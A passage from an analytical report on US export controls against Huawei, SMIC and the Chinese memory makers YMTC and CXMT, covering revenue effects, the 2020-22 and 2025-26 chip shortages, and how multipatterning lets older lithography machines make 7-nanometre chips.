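Huawei replaced software more successfully in China than abroad. HarmonyOS ran on more than 220 million Huawei devices by the end of 2021, according to Huawei's *Annual Report 2021*. Most were existing phones that Huawei had updated from Android. Outside China, app developers had little reason to rewrite their apps for a shrinking number of Huawei users.

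Design software took the longest to replace of the chip inputs. American companies dominate the market for the tools engineers use to lay out and check chips. Huawei could keep using the versions it had, but without support or updates for newer processes. In March 2023 it announced that it and Chinese partners had built tools for chips made at 14 nanometres and older processes, several generations behind the leading edge.

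Huawei did not find a chipmaker as advanced as TSMC. The last processor TSMC made for it in 2020 used a 5-nanometre process, one generation ahead of the one used for the chip in Huawei's 2023 phone. Analysts found memory from the Korean company SK Hynix in that phone. SK Hynix said it no longer did business with Huawei, so the memory chips probably came from old stock or through intermediaries.

### Which measure did the damage

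The 2019 listing hurt Huawei mostly outside China. Converge Digest's *Huawei reports robust 2019 revenue* (2020) puts revenue growth that year at 36.2 percent in China and 0.7 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, where revenue had grown by about 24 percent in 2018. In the rest of Asia, revenue fell by 13.9 percent. China provided almost all of the RMB 138 billion increase in total revenue. Some Chinese customers bought Huawei phones out of patriotism, so the listing may have raised sales there.

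The company also did better than it had feared. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, warned in June 2019 that revenue would be about $100 billion that year, $30 billion below plan. Actual revenue was about $122 billion.

The 2020 figures reflect the pandemic as well as the two measures. Converge Digest's *Huawei's 2020 domestic revenue rose 15.4%* reports that revenue fell in every region outside China, including by 12.2 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa and 24.5 percent in the Americas. Growth had already slowed before TSMC stopped deliveries, so the chip rule cannot explain all of the year's results. The loss of Google services, closed shops and government limits on Huawei's 5G equipment also contributed.

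The evidence points strongly to the 2020 rule as the cause of the fall in Huawei's sales in 2021. The fall came after chip deliveries stopped and was concentrated in phones, which needed the most advanced chips in the largest numbers. It also spread to China, where losing Google's services made no difference. A general slump cannot explain it, because worldwide phone sales rose in 2021. The chip shortage may have made the fall worse, but rivals facing the same shortage increased their phone sales.

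Footnote 1 still depended on the 2019 listing, which created the entry it marked. The year between the two measures gave Huawei time to build up stocks and redesign its products, which delayed the fall and probably made it shallower.

### Crippled, or pushed into independence?

One reading is that the controls crippled a leading company for about three years. This fits the phone figures well, and the 5G gap between late 2020 and August 2023 is hard to explain otherwise. How much Huawei lost depends on what it would have sold without the controls. Its revenue shortfall over 2021 to 2023 is about RMB 690 billion if revenue would have stayed at its 2020 level, and about RMB 970 billion if it would have grown by 5 percent a year. Revenue in 2025 was still more than a fifth below the 5 percent growth path.

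Neither baseline is reliable. Worldwide phone sales fell by about a tenth in 2022, so even the flat baseline is somewhat too high. Huawei was also losing network contracts for reasons other than the controls. Australia had kept it out of 5G networks in 2018, before the listing. But Britain decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by 2027 largely because of the new US chip rule, which officials thought would force Huawei to use less trustworthy parts. A fair estimate would count the British loss as an effect of the controls and leave out the Australian one.

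The other reading is that the controls drove Huawei to build a domestic supply chain. Ren said in 2023 that the company had replaced 13,000 components with Chinese ones and redesigned 4,000 circuit boards in three years. These are his own figures, but the Chinese parts in the Mate 60 support the general claim. The controls deserve only part of the credit, because Huawei was already wary of depending on foreign suppliers. HiSilicon, founded in 2004, had been developing backup chips for years, and the ZTE ban had given Huawei a reason to prepare before BIS listed it.

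Research spending is weaker evidence for this reading than it seems. Huawei reported that it spent 22.4 percent of its revenue on research in 2021, the highest share in ten years, but the share rose because revenue fell sharply. Research spending itself grew by less than 1 percent that year. The large increase, about 30 percent, came in 2019, when revenue was still growing quickly. Spending rose by another 13 percent in 2022.

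Demand probably mattered more than research money. Before 2019, a Chinese maker of radio chips or design software had to persuade Huawei to give up a better foreign product. Afterwards, Huawei needed such suppliers to succeed and could offer them engineers, test results and large orders. The controls thus sped up, perhaps by several years, a shift that Huawei and the Chinese government already wanted. Huawei was losing sales at the same time, so the two readings are compatible, though the first is better documented.

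By 2024 Huawei's total revenue was almost back to its 2020 level, but its sales outside China were about RMB 250 billion, down from about RMB 350 billion in 2018. Chinese suppliers could replace many of the parts Huawei had lost, but foreign customers had meanwhile switched to other phone brands and, in several countries, other network suppliers.

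## SMIC and the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022

SMIC, China's largest foundry and the maker of the processor in Huawei's 2023 phone, had been on the Entity List since December 2020. BIS listed it just as carmakers and electronics firms around the world were running short of chips. Over the next two years its revenue rose by 86 percent. BIS had aimed the listing at SMIC's most advanced production, while the shortage was worst in the older kinds of chip that provided most of its sales.

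### Only what is "uniquely required"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added SMIC and ten related companies to the Entity List on 18 December 2020, citing evidence of dealings with China's military industry. The licence requirement was as broad as Huawei's, but the presumption of denial covered only items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nanometres and below, and BIS would review applications for all other items case by case.

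The nanometre figures refer to generations of manufacturing process. A smaller number means more transistors fit in the same area. SMIC's best process in regular production in 2020 was 14 nanometres, two generations behind TSMC's.

Very little equipment is unique to one generation, and a machine that etches or coats wafers for 14-nanometre chips can usually do the same work at 7 nanometres. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed noted that BIS had not specified which items it considered uniquely required, and Dorsey & Whitney (2021) pointed out that the wording let SMIC keep importing for its older processes. Michael McCaul, then the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned Commerce within days that the listing might restrict almost nothing.

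The one clear case of a supplier that could not be replaced was in extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest patterns on a chip and which only the Dutch company ASML can supply. ASML had been unable to get a licence to ship such a machine to SMIC since 2019, according to Nikkei reporting cited in *China's biggest chipmaker added to Entity List*. The strictest part of the listing therefore mostly confirmed a loss SMIC had already suffered. Reuters' *SMIC says US blacklisting will hurt its advanced technology R&D* (2020) reports that SMIC told investors the listing would seriously harm its research at 10 nanometres and below but would have no major short-term effect on its business.

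Between 9 November 2020 and 20 April 2021, BIS approved about 90 percent of applications for licences to supply SMIC, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). The 188 approved licences were worth more than $41 billion. The period begins before the listing because BIS had written to individual suppliers in September 2020, telling them to apply for licences for some goods. The total is about nine times what SMIC spent on plant and equipment in 2021, so most of the approved goods cannot have been delivered. Still, the approvals show that licensing did not set a low limit on what SMIC could buy.

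### Full factories

SMIC expected the listing to hurt its results more than it did. In February 2021, SMIC (2021) forecast mid-to-high single-digit revenue growth for the year and a gross margin of around 15 percent, citing the listing as a reason for caution. Revenue grew by 39 percent, and the gross margin was 31 percent.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.9 billion | $5.4 billion | $7.3 billion |
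| Growth in revenue | 25% | 39% | 34% |
| Gross margin | 23.6% | 30.8% | 38% |
| Capacity use | 95.5% (last quarter) | Full all year | 92% (79.5% in last quarter) |
| Capital spending | $5.7 billion | $4.5 billion | $6.35 billion |
| Research, share of revenue | 17.3% | 11.7% | 10.1% |

Higher prices explain much of SMIC's revenue growth. The company shipped 22 percent more wafers in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier but earned 61 percent more revenue, or about a third more per wafer (SMIC 2022). Some of the increase per wafer came from selling a larger share of more expensive products. SMIC called the shortage "a rare opportunity" and in the same sentence complained of the "many obstacles" its export-control listing had created.

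In Pan's (2023) figures, SMIC's research spending fell as a share of revenue, mainly because revenue rose. In dollars, the spending dipped by about 6 percent in 2021 and was above its 2020 level in 2022.

The damage was concentrated in SMIC's newest lines. On a February 2021 call with analysts, co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said the company had lost one of its biggest customers and needed a quarter to fill the gap (Alpha Spread, *Earnings Call Transcript*). He did not name the customer, but Huawei is the obvious candidate, because the 2020 chip rule bound SMIC as well as TSMC. SMIC had just installed capacity for 15,000 wafers a month for FinFET chips, which use transistors with a raised fin and which it makes at 14 nanometres and below, and those lines were now partly idle. Its older lines were full, and Zhao spoke of "a very big shortage" at 40, 55, 150 and 180 nanometres.

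By the end of 2021, SMIC had found other orders for its advanced lines. Chips at 28 nanometres and below made up 18.6 percent of its wafer sales, up from 5 percent a year before.

### What the customers did

*Trump's China tech war backfires on automakers as chips run short* (Klayman and Nellis, 2021) reported that one carmaker had moved its chip production from SMIC to TSMC, which was already overbooked. Other customers were looking for another factory because they feared that new restrictions might interrupt production.

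Most American customers stayed with SMIC and bought more. American companies' spending there rose from about $270 million in the last quarter of 2020 to $310 million in the last quarter of 2021. Their share of SMIC's revenue fell from 27.7 to 19.6 percent over the same period because Chinese customers nearly doubled their spending, from about $550 million to $1.08 billion. American chip designers could still lawfully buy from SMIC, and those with no other manufacturer available had little reason to stop.

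Carmakers needed the kind of chip that BIS had not targeted. They were short of chips at 40 to 90 nanometres, according to S&P Global's *Global chip famine, now or forever?*, and 60 percent of the chips in Ford's vehicles were at 55 nanometres or larger. Customers asked SMIC for more of these chips, but *SMIC downplays impact of automotive chip shortage on it* (Huang, 2021) quotes Zhao as saying that car chips were a small part of SMIC's business. SMIC therefore could not have ended the carmakers' shortage even without a listing.

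### Did the controls make the shortage worse?

Industry officials told Klayman and Nellis that US action against Chinese chip companies had in some cases made the shortage worse. The claim covers both the listing of SMIC and the stockpiling that followed the measures against Huawei, and the evidence for each is different.

SMIC's listing came too late to have started the shortage. *Understanding the global chip shortages* (Kleinhans and Hess, 2021) puts average use of the world's chip plants at 95 percent in the third quarter of 2020, before SMIC was listed. A wafer takes about 90 days to process. Even if SMIC had started no new wafers after its listing on 18 December, the loss would have reached carmakers in March, and they were already closing assembly lines in January.

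SMIC also ran at full capacity throughout 2021, so the listing did not idle any of its existing older lines. When the carmaker moved to TSMC, another buyer took its place at SMIC. The move took time, because a chip has to be adapted to a new foundry's process and tested on it, but it did not change the world's chip output.

The listing may have delayed new capacity. SMIC trimmed its 2020 spending plan from $5.9 billion to $5.7 billion partly because the listing made some deliveries late or uncertain, according to SMM's *SMIC's fourth quarter profit increased by 202.1%*. The older-process capacity SMIC planned to add in 2021 equaled about 11 percent of its total capacity at the end of 2021. SMIC had roughly 5 percent of the world foundry market, so losing the whole addition would have reduced world foundry output by about half a percent. The percentage loss would have been larger in the older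 processes where SMIC is strong. Equipment makers were late everywhere in 2021, however, so the listing can account for only part of the delay.

Stockpiling probably mattered more. Huawei bought heavily before the September 2020 deadline, and its rivals then bought chips to take over its market share. Kleinhans and Hess write that other Chinese companies began hoarding because they feared being listed themselves. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that firms that had barely kept stocks were now building up three to six months' worth (Slashdot's *Huawei Blames US for Global Chip Supply Crunch*). Xu had an interest in blaming Washington, but stockpiling could still have had a strong effect. A firm that goes from one month of stock to four within a year has to buy fifteen months' worth of chips in twelve, which raises its orders by a quarter even if its sales don't grow.

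Nobody has measured how many firms did this. Some buyers also placed the same order with several suppliers, although TSMC's chairman said that his company could tell such orders from real ones (South China Morning Post's *Why there is a global semiconductor shortage*). Pandemic demand for laptops and servers, along with fires, droughts and power cuts at chip plants, would have caused a severe shortage anyway. Carmakers' habits made the shortage worse for them. Fortune (2021) reported that Toyota, which had stockpiled chips early, had come through the shortage easily as of May 2021, while Nissan was stopping production lines. Toyota had also cut some American output in January, however.

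### Replacing American machines

Many Dutch and Japanese machines stayed below the 25 percent limit on American content, so the listing did not cover them. In March 2021 SMIC disclosed that it had ordered $1.2 billion of equipment from ASML over the previous year, and that the two companies had extended their purchase agreement to the end of 2021. It also kept buying from Tokyo Electron and other Japanese makers. SMIC had never depended on American machines for lithography, and for etching and coating it could choose between American suppliers, who needed licences, and Japanese ones, who mostly did not.

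In October 2022 the United States restricted equipment for any Chinese plant making advanced chips, whoever owned it. The Dutch and Japanese governments followed in 2023, after months of American pressure. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July and the Dutch ones on 1 September, and ASML could still deliver some of the affected machines until the end of the year. Chinese chipmakers used the interval to buy equipment, and China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. It reached 49 percent in the first quarter of 2024. Much of this equipment went to plants making older chips, which the new controls did not cover.

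SMIC also bought ahead of the controls. In November 2022, with demand for phone chips falling, it raised its capital budget for the year from $5.0 billion to $6.6 billion (SMIC (2022)). The extra money was to prepay for machines for its new plants, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *SMIC's sales up 34% in 2022, but profits down 26% in Q4* (2023). In 2023 SMIC spent about $7.5 billion on plant and equipment, more than its revenue of $6.3 billion. A stock of machines lasts much longer than Huawei's stock of processors, since a lithography machine can run for decades if the owner can get parts and service. SMIC also ordered about two years' supply of materials from Taiwan in 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC Stockpiles Raw Materials Ahead of Possible U.S. Sanctions*.

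SMIC also expanded through subsidiaries that were not among the eleven companies BIS had named in 2020. SMIC (2023) reported that one of their new plants, in Beijing, had begun pilot production and that two more were under construction in Shanghai and Tianjin. The Beijing plant still fell one to two quarters behind schedule because it lacked "bottleneck equipment".

In *Letter to Under Secretary Estevez re SMIC Export Control Enforcement*, McCaul (2024) complained that even the listed parts of SMIC were treated unequally. By then, he wrote, only SMIC South, the Shanghai subsidiary with the most advanced line, faced a presumption of denial. BIS could refuse it a machine and approve the same machine for a neighbouring SMIC plant, joined to it by a "wafer bridge" that let wafers pass between them. McCaul treated SMIC South's 7-nanometre chips as proof that someone had broken the rules, but they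 are weaker evidence than that, because SMIC could lawfully have bought many of the machines for 14-nanometre work. Fortune (2024) reported in March that SMIC had used American equipment, from Applied Materials and Lam Research, to make Huawei's phone chip. Even if SMIC bought the equipment lawfully, the 2020 chip rule covers supplying the finished chip to Huawei.

Chinese toolmakers were the last alternative, and in December 2024 BIS added 136 Chinese firms to the list, among them Naura, the country's largest maker of chip equipment. Caixin's *Chinese Chip Firms Play Down Impact of New U.S. Export Curbs* (2024) reported that Naura's shares fell by about 4 percent and that the company told investors its business would not suffer materially. Naura's revenue grew by about 30 percent in the first half of 2025. Chinese toolmakers had by then made progress in etching and ion implantation but still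 relied on some foreign components, so the listing is more likely to hurt their next generation of machines than their current sales. Lithography was their weakest area, and SMIC's most advanced chips depended on machines that ASML had already delivered.

### How older machines make 7-nanometre chips

A lithography machine works like a slide projector in reverse. It shines light through a patterned plate, the mask, and shrinks the image onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The plant then etches the pattern into the layer beneath. The finest detail one exposure can print depends on the wavelength of the light and on the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects:

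smallest half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The smallest half-pitch a machine can print, which is half the distance from one line to the next, equals k times the wavelength of the light divided by the aperture, and k cannot go below 0.25. ASML's best machines before extreme ultraviolet, called immersion machines because they keep water between lens and wafer, use light of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35. That gives a half-pitch of about 36 nanometres. In practice, one exposure prints lines nearly 80 nanometres apart, and a 7-nanometre chip needs some of them about 40 apart. Extreme ultraviolet light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, short enough to print such lines in one exposure.

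A plant without it can build the dense pattern out of two sparse ones:

1. Print every second line, with the lines 80 nanometres apart.
2. Etch those lines into a hard layer and coat the wafer again.
3. Shift the wafer by 40 nanometres and print the missing lines through a second mask.
4. Etch again, which leaves lines 40 nanometres apart.

Another version needs only one exposure for the lines. The plant prints sparse lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines, leaving two thin walls where each line stood. Repeating this halves the spacing again. Further exposures cut the lines to length.

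TSMC had already made its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018 without extreme ultraviolet machines. SMIC needed immersion machines to do the same, and its listing in 2020 left it free to buy them.

The first drawback of exposing a layer several times is lower throughput. An immersion machine can expose about 275 wafers an hour. If a layer takes four exposures, the same machine finishes fewer than 70 an hour, and each exposure needs its own coating, etching, cleaning and measuring. Only the finest layers need multiple exposures, but they occupy the machines that SMIC finds hardest to replace.

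The second is yield, the share of chips that work. The exposures must line up to within two or three nanometres, and every added step can ruin some chips. If the extra passes add 100 steps and each ruins 0.5 percent of the chips, only 61 percent will still work. Yield is lower for large chips because each is more likely to contain a defect. A process that yields 80 percent on chips of one square centimetre would yield about 26 percent on chips of six square centimetres, which is one reason phone processors, which are small, came first.

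SMIC does not publish its yields. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC's yield on advanced chips was less than a third of TSMC's and that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC. A year later the newspaper put the yield on Huawei's large AI processors at close to 40 percent, twice that of the year before. Both reports relied on unnamed people in the industry, and their figures are for different chips.

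### When the chips turned up

A White House review in June 2021 judged that SMIC "can only produce at the 14 nm node", in the words quoted by WorldECR (2021). SMIC's 7-nanometre chips were probably on sale within weeks. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see who made them and how, has provided most of the evidence since:

| Date of finding | Product | Process |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | A bitcoin-mining chip, on sale since about July 2021 | SMIC's first 7-nanometre version |
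| September 2023 | Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone | Second 7-nanometre version |
| December 2024 | Huawei's Mate 70 phones | The same, slightly improved |
| December 2025 | Huawei's Mate 80 phones | Third version, between 7 and 5 nanometres |

SMIC had done the main work on its 7-nanometre process before BIS listed the company, which weakens the case that the listing delayed it at 7 nanometres. Liang Mong Song, one of SMIC's two co-chief executives, wrote in a resignation letter that the process was finished and trial production could begin in April 2021. The letter leaked to the Chinese press in December 2020.

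SMIC's delay behind TSMC grew in the later generation. Its 7-nanometre chips appeared about three years after TSMC's. The process it used for the Mate 80 came more than five years after TSMC's 5-nanometre chips and, according to TechInsights, is still considerably less dense. Most of the increase probably comes from the refusal of extreme ultraviolet machines since 2019 and the equipment controls of 2022 and 2023. The 2020 listing added little to these restrictions.

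### SMIC in 2026

SMIC entered 2026 as the world's third-largest foundry, with revenue of about $9.3 billion in 2025, but outsiders know less about its advanced production than before. Its results for the last quarter of 2021 broke down sales by process, while those a year later gave only wafer size. Outsiders' information about its most advanced lines comes from teardowns and press reports, which have differed on its progress. In November 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that China's chip advances had stalled, with Huawei's next AI processors stuck at 7 nanometres. In December 2025, TechInsights found a denser process in Huawei's Mate 80.

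Demand for SMIC's most advanced chips still exceeds what it can make. investingLive's *Huawei gains state backing as chip shortages worsen under U.S. curbs* reported that Beijing had told SMIC to give Huawei priority for these chips, and described poor yields alongside rapidly growing output. Chinese extreme ultraviolet machines, which would reduce the need for repeated exposure, are further off. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced the light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

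## Chinese memory makers in the shortage of 2025 and 2026

BIS listed SMIC during one chip shortage. The next shortage, in memory chips, began in 2025, when China had two large producers. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), in Wuhan, has been on the Entity List since December 2022. It makes NAND, which stores files in phones, laptops and servers. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), in Hefei, makes DRAM and is not on the list, although US controls on chipmaking equipment apply to both companies. Both were founded in 2016 and relied on state money to grow. In 2026 both made record profits, and YMTC, the listed company, was closer to its foreign rivals in technology than CXMT was.

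### YMTC loses Apple and its suppliers

In 2022 Apple was close to buying NAND from YMTC for iPhones sold in China. That September Marco Rubio, then a senator, and three colleagues from both parties wrote a letter expressing "extreme concern" about the plan. They objected to it "no matter the intended market", according to The Wire China, a news magazine. Nikkei reported in October that Apple had finished months of testing to approve the chips but had put the plan on hold. No rule barred the purchase, and BIS did not list YMTC until two months later. Giving up the deal cost Apple little, because NAND was in surplus and its price was falling.

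YMTC also lost most of its supply of American equipment before the listing. NAND chips stack memory cells in layers, and more layers hold more data on the same area. On 7 October 2022 BIS began requiring licences for American machines and parts going to any Chinese plant that makes NAND with 128 layers or more, and for Americans helping to run one. YMTC's main products were at or above that limit. Lam Research and KLA, which supplied many of its etching and measuring machines, pulled their engineers out within days, according to press reports. The listing in December extended the presumption of denial to everything else under US jurisdiction, including parts for older production lines. BIS said it listed YMTC because of the risk that the company would pass goods on to Huawei.

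In December 2022, the market researcher TrendForce forecast that the listing might force YMTC out of the 3D NAND market by 2024. The company cut about a tenth of its staff early the next year.

### How YMTC recovered

That forecast was wrong. State investors put about $7 billion into YMTC in early 2023, according to press reports. TechInsights had already found a YMTC chip on sale in late 2022 with 232 layers, among the highest counts of any maker. But YMTC had made that chip with machines it bought before the controls.

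Replacing those machines took longer. Press reports in 2025 estimated that about 45 percent of YMTC's equipment was Chinese, against less than 30 percent at other large Chinese chipmakers, and described plans for a trial line with only Chinese tools. These estimates are rough because nobody outside the plants can count the machines, but the difference is large. It is also expected, since a firm that faces a presumption of denial on every American part has more reason to accept a worse Chinese machine than a firm that can still buy some American machines.

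YMTC's chip design also suited its situation. The company builds memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then bonds the two together, a method it calls Xtacking. This lets it add layers using equipment it already has, according to Seo, in the Korean-language *'SSD 경쟁자' 中 YMTC는 6조 IPO…솔리다임도 실탄 시급*. The method is good enough that Samsung has licensed YMTC's bonding patents, which the listing does not prevent.

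YMTC's share of world NAND revenue rose from 9 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 14 percent a year later, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited by Seo. By the second quarter of 2026 it shipped 16.5 percent of the world's NAND, third behind Samsung and SK Hynix and ahead of Japan's Kioxia and America's Micron. The company wants to be first by the end of 2027 (Wang 2026, *YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027*).

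### CXMT, controlled but not listed

CXMT has been under equipment controls for as long as YMTC, but for the first two years its controls were easier to satisfy. The 2022 rule covered plants making DRAM at 18 nanometres or below. CXMT had started out at about 19 nanometres, just outside the limit, and suppliers could argue that their machines were for that process. BIS replaced the test in December 2024 and tightened the new one in January 2025. The test is now based on the size of each memory cell and how much data is stored per square millimetre. Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at a University of California institute, told The Wire China that industry lobbying had created the earlier loopholes. He called the controls on Chinese memory makers "a huge disappointment".

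Pressure to list CXMT has since grown. After Reuters revealed in June 2026 that the administration was holding back a listing the committee had already approved, members of Congress from both parties demanded the listing in a letter of 14 July. On 12 November Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked the Commerce Department to deny CXMT American technology and bar it from the US market, according to Reuters' *Republican senator urges ban on Chinese chipmaker CXMT from US market* (2026). BIS resumed listing firms later that month, but all seven it named were in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. CXMT was therefore still unlisted in late November 2026.

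The Pentagon put CXMT on its 1260H list in January 2025 and kept it there after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). On 28 August CXMT sued in a federal court in Washington to be removed, saying that it makes its chips "for civilian and commercial use", according to The News International's *CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese Military Company' blacklist designation* (2026). A Shanghai lawyer quoted in *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026) said the case would test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry are enough to designate a company as military. Winning would help CXMT's reputation with American customers, but it would not change the equipment controls or stop BIS from listing the company.

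| | YMTC | CXMT |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | NAND | DRAM |
| Entity List | Since December 2022 | Not listed in late November 2026 |
| Share of world revenue | 9% (early 2025), 14% (early 2026) | 5% (third quarter 2025), 9% (third quarter 2026) |
| Latest known quarterly net profit | RMB 33.4 billion (first quarter 2026) | RMB 54.4 billion (third quarter 2026) |
| Distance behind the leaders | About one generation | About two generations |

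A listing may do harm that the table does not show. Before BIS listed YMTC, it was closer to the leading firms than CXMT was, and the two companies need different machines. YMTC makes NAND, which improves mostly by stacking more layers, and that takes good etching and coating tools. CXMT makes DRAM, which requires finer patterns. The leading DRAM firms draw these with ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which no Chinese company can buy. The equipment controls therefore hold CXMT back more than YMTC, and this may hide any extra damage the listing did to YMTC. The comparison does show that the listing was not enough to stop a firm with state funding, a working process and some domestic suppliers, whereas Fujian Jinhua had only state funding.

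### Where the memory went

AI servers use HBM beside their AI processors, ordinary DRAM beside their other processors, and NAND drives to hold data. HBM takes the most factory space. Micron has said that it needs about three times as much wafer area as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. If a maker moves 20 of its 100 wafers from ordinary DRAM to HBM, it loses 20 units of ordinary DRAM and gains less than 7 units of HBM, so it makes about 13 percent less memory from the same number of wafers.

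The world's three big DRAM makers, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, shifted production towards HBM because it was more profitable. The Wire China cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used 92 percent of the world's HBM in 2025. Data centres also took a growing share of NAND. Their drives made up 48 percent of the NAND storage capacity shipped in the second quarter of 2026, up from 26 percent a year before. The market researcher IDC expected the supply of DRAM and NAND to grow by only 16 and 17 percent respectively in 2026.

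Estimates of the price rise vary with the product and the kind of sale. Counterpoint, cited by The Wire China, found that DRAM and NAND prices rose more than sevenfold in the year to February 2026. *The True Cost of Cheap Chips* (Akhter 2026) puts DRAM prices in August at roughly four times their level of the previous autumn. TechRadar's *Global memory shortage forces top PC makers like HP and Asus* reports that spot prices, which buyers pay for immediate delivery outside a contract, rose by at least 400 percent, or fivefold, over twelve months. Large buyers with contracts usually pay less than the spot price in a shortage, but Dell and HP still raised their computer prices, and IDC expected the PC market to shrink by more than 11 percent in 2026.

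### How buyers moved

By February 2026 HP was testing CXMT's DRAM and Dell was evaluating it. HP planned to watch the market until about the middle of the year and then, if prices were still high, use the chips in products sold outside the United States. Acer and Asus left more of the search for chips to the Chinese manufacturers that assemble their laptops. *Why HP, Dell and others PC makers are exploring Chinese memory chips* (Singh, 2026) summarises the Nikkei reporting on these steps.

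An executive at a gaming PC company told Nikkei that approving a new memory supplier takes around six months. Ordinary memory chips follow a common industry standard, so a CXMT chip should work in place of a Samsung one, but the PC maker still has to check that signals arrive cleanly at full speed, that the chips do not overheat, and that each laptop model runs reliably with them. HP, Asus and Acer finished these checks around the middle of 2026, which fits the estimate. Huawei needed three years to replace its 5G processor because, unlike CXMT's chips, the replacement did not yet exist. But even six months is too long to help a company that starts looking for a new supplier after it has run short.

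By August all three companies were shipping CXMT chips in a few laptop models sold only outside the United States. They can turn to CXMT again later without repeating all the work of approving it as a supplier.

Apple first approached the Commerce Department in about May 2026, seeking a guarantee that BIS would not list CXMT, according to *Apple wants US approval to buy chips from CXMT* (Constantin, 2026). Akhter adds that Apple offered to use the chips only in products sold in China, much as in 2022. A listing would not have barred Apple from buying the chips, but Apple probably worried that it could disrupt CXMT's production by cutting off parts and would make Apple a target in Congress.

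In August, Lutnick said publicly that the administration opposed the purchase. Apple had dropped the idea in 2022, but this time it did not. Its chief operating officer, Sabih Khan, said the company had "to look at all options", Stanciuc reports. The law on buying from a Chinese memory maker was the same both times, but in 2022 Apple could easily get NAND elsewhere, while in 2026 it was short of memory and its suppliers could charge what they wanted.

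### What held buyers back

Laptop makers kept their purchases small mainly because they feared their existing suppliers, according to TechRadar's account of Nikkei's reporting. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron hold more than 90 percent of the DRAM market. An executive at one PC company said, "We dare not source too much from CXMT at this moment."

The fear makes sense in a shortage, when suppliers decide who gets how much. Suppose a PC maker gets 30 units from each of the three big suppliers and buys 5 more from CXMT. If one of the three responds by cutting its deliveries by a fifth, the PC maker loses 6 units to gain 5. There is no public evidence that any of the three has punished a customer in this way, and the executives who described the worry did so anonymously. They also had a reason to play down Washington's role, because they would not want to offend the US government either.

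US politics probably explains why none of the laptops go to American buyers, since fear of Samsung would apply equally in Europe. Marcus Chen of the electronics distributor Fusion Worldwide told The Wire China that the threat of future controls could also deter American companies from long-term deals with either Chinese firm, but that many customers would now take any memory they could get.

CXMT had little memory to spare. In 2025, 97 percent of its revenue came from mainland China and Hong Kong, where its customers include Huawei, Xiaomi, Lenovo, Alibaba and ByteDance. Its prices were no lower than Samsung's. Lee (2026), in *PC brands reportedly rush to secure CXMT memory*, reported in July that signs that US policy was easing had set off a rush of orders and that CXMT's output was booked to the end of 2027. TechRadar reported that buyers could not book beyond the current quarter. Both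 reports can be true if customers with long-term contracts have taken most of the output and new customers can get only what is left each quarter. CXMT's chief executive has said that the company signed such contracts with several major customers, according to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

No law stopped buyers from purchasing memory from either firm. In July, the chair of the House committee on competition with China asked the administration to forbid American companies to do so (TechNews' *美國會議員籲川普政府，禁止美企採購中國記憶體晶片* (2026)).

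Akhter, a Microsoft lawyer writing in a personal capacity, argues that even chips that never leave China would help CXMT become a global competitor, because Apple's approval would encourage other companies to buy from it. This argument is stronger for the years after the shortage than for the shortage itself. While CXMT can sell every chip it makes, a ban on American purchases would cost it almost nothing, because Chinese customers would buy the chips Apple had wanted. The ban would start to matter once memory was plentiful and CXMT had to look for customers.

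### What the shortage paid for

CXMT had lost money for years before the shortage. In the third quarter of 2026 its revenue was RMB 118.7 billion, more than seven times the figure a year earlier, and 46 percent of that was net profit, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5 to 9 percent over the same year. The gain in share accounts for a factor of 1.8, so total DRAM revenue must have grown about fourfold. Since world output grew by much less than a quarter, nearly all of that growth came from higher prices.

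The profits are large compared with what a memory plant costs. CXMT's third-quarter profit was about $8 billion, more than the $5.7 billion that Fujian Jinhua's whole plant was to cost in 2018. CXMT also raised RMB 66.6 billion in July by selling shares in Shanghai, Asia's largest share offering of the year. YMTC's parent has applied to raise RMB 33 billion the same way, slightly less than YMTC earned in the first quarter of 2026 alone.

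Shortage profits can therefore pay for much of the expansion that the controls were meant to slow. Before 2025 these firms depended on the Chinese government to cover their losses and build their plants, but now the money comes from their customers. Morgan Stanley expects CXMT to be able to process 500,000 wafers a month by 2028, about 15 percent of the world's DRAM capacity. Chinese toolmakers also benefit. AMEC, which makes etching machines, had record orders in the first nine months of 2026, and memory makers placed about 60 percent of them. A toolmaker with that many orders can test and improve its machines in working plants, and American suppliers had little reason to help it do so.

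CXMT would probably have made the money without any foreign buyers, because demand in China alone exceeded what it could make. It might also have done so if BIS had listed it in 2025, judging by YMTC, whose profits rose just as steeply. But a listing could have made it harder for CXMT to keep running the American machines it needed to profit from high prices.

### What equipment controls still prevent

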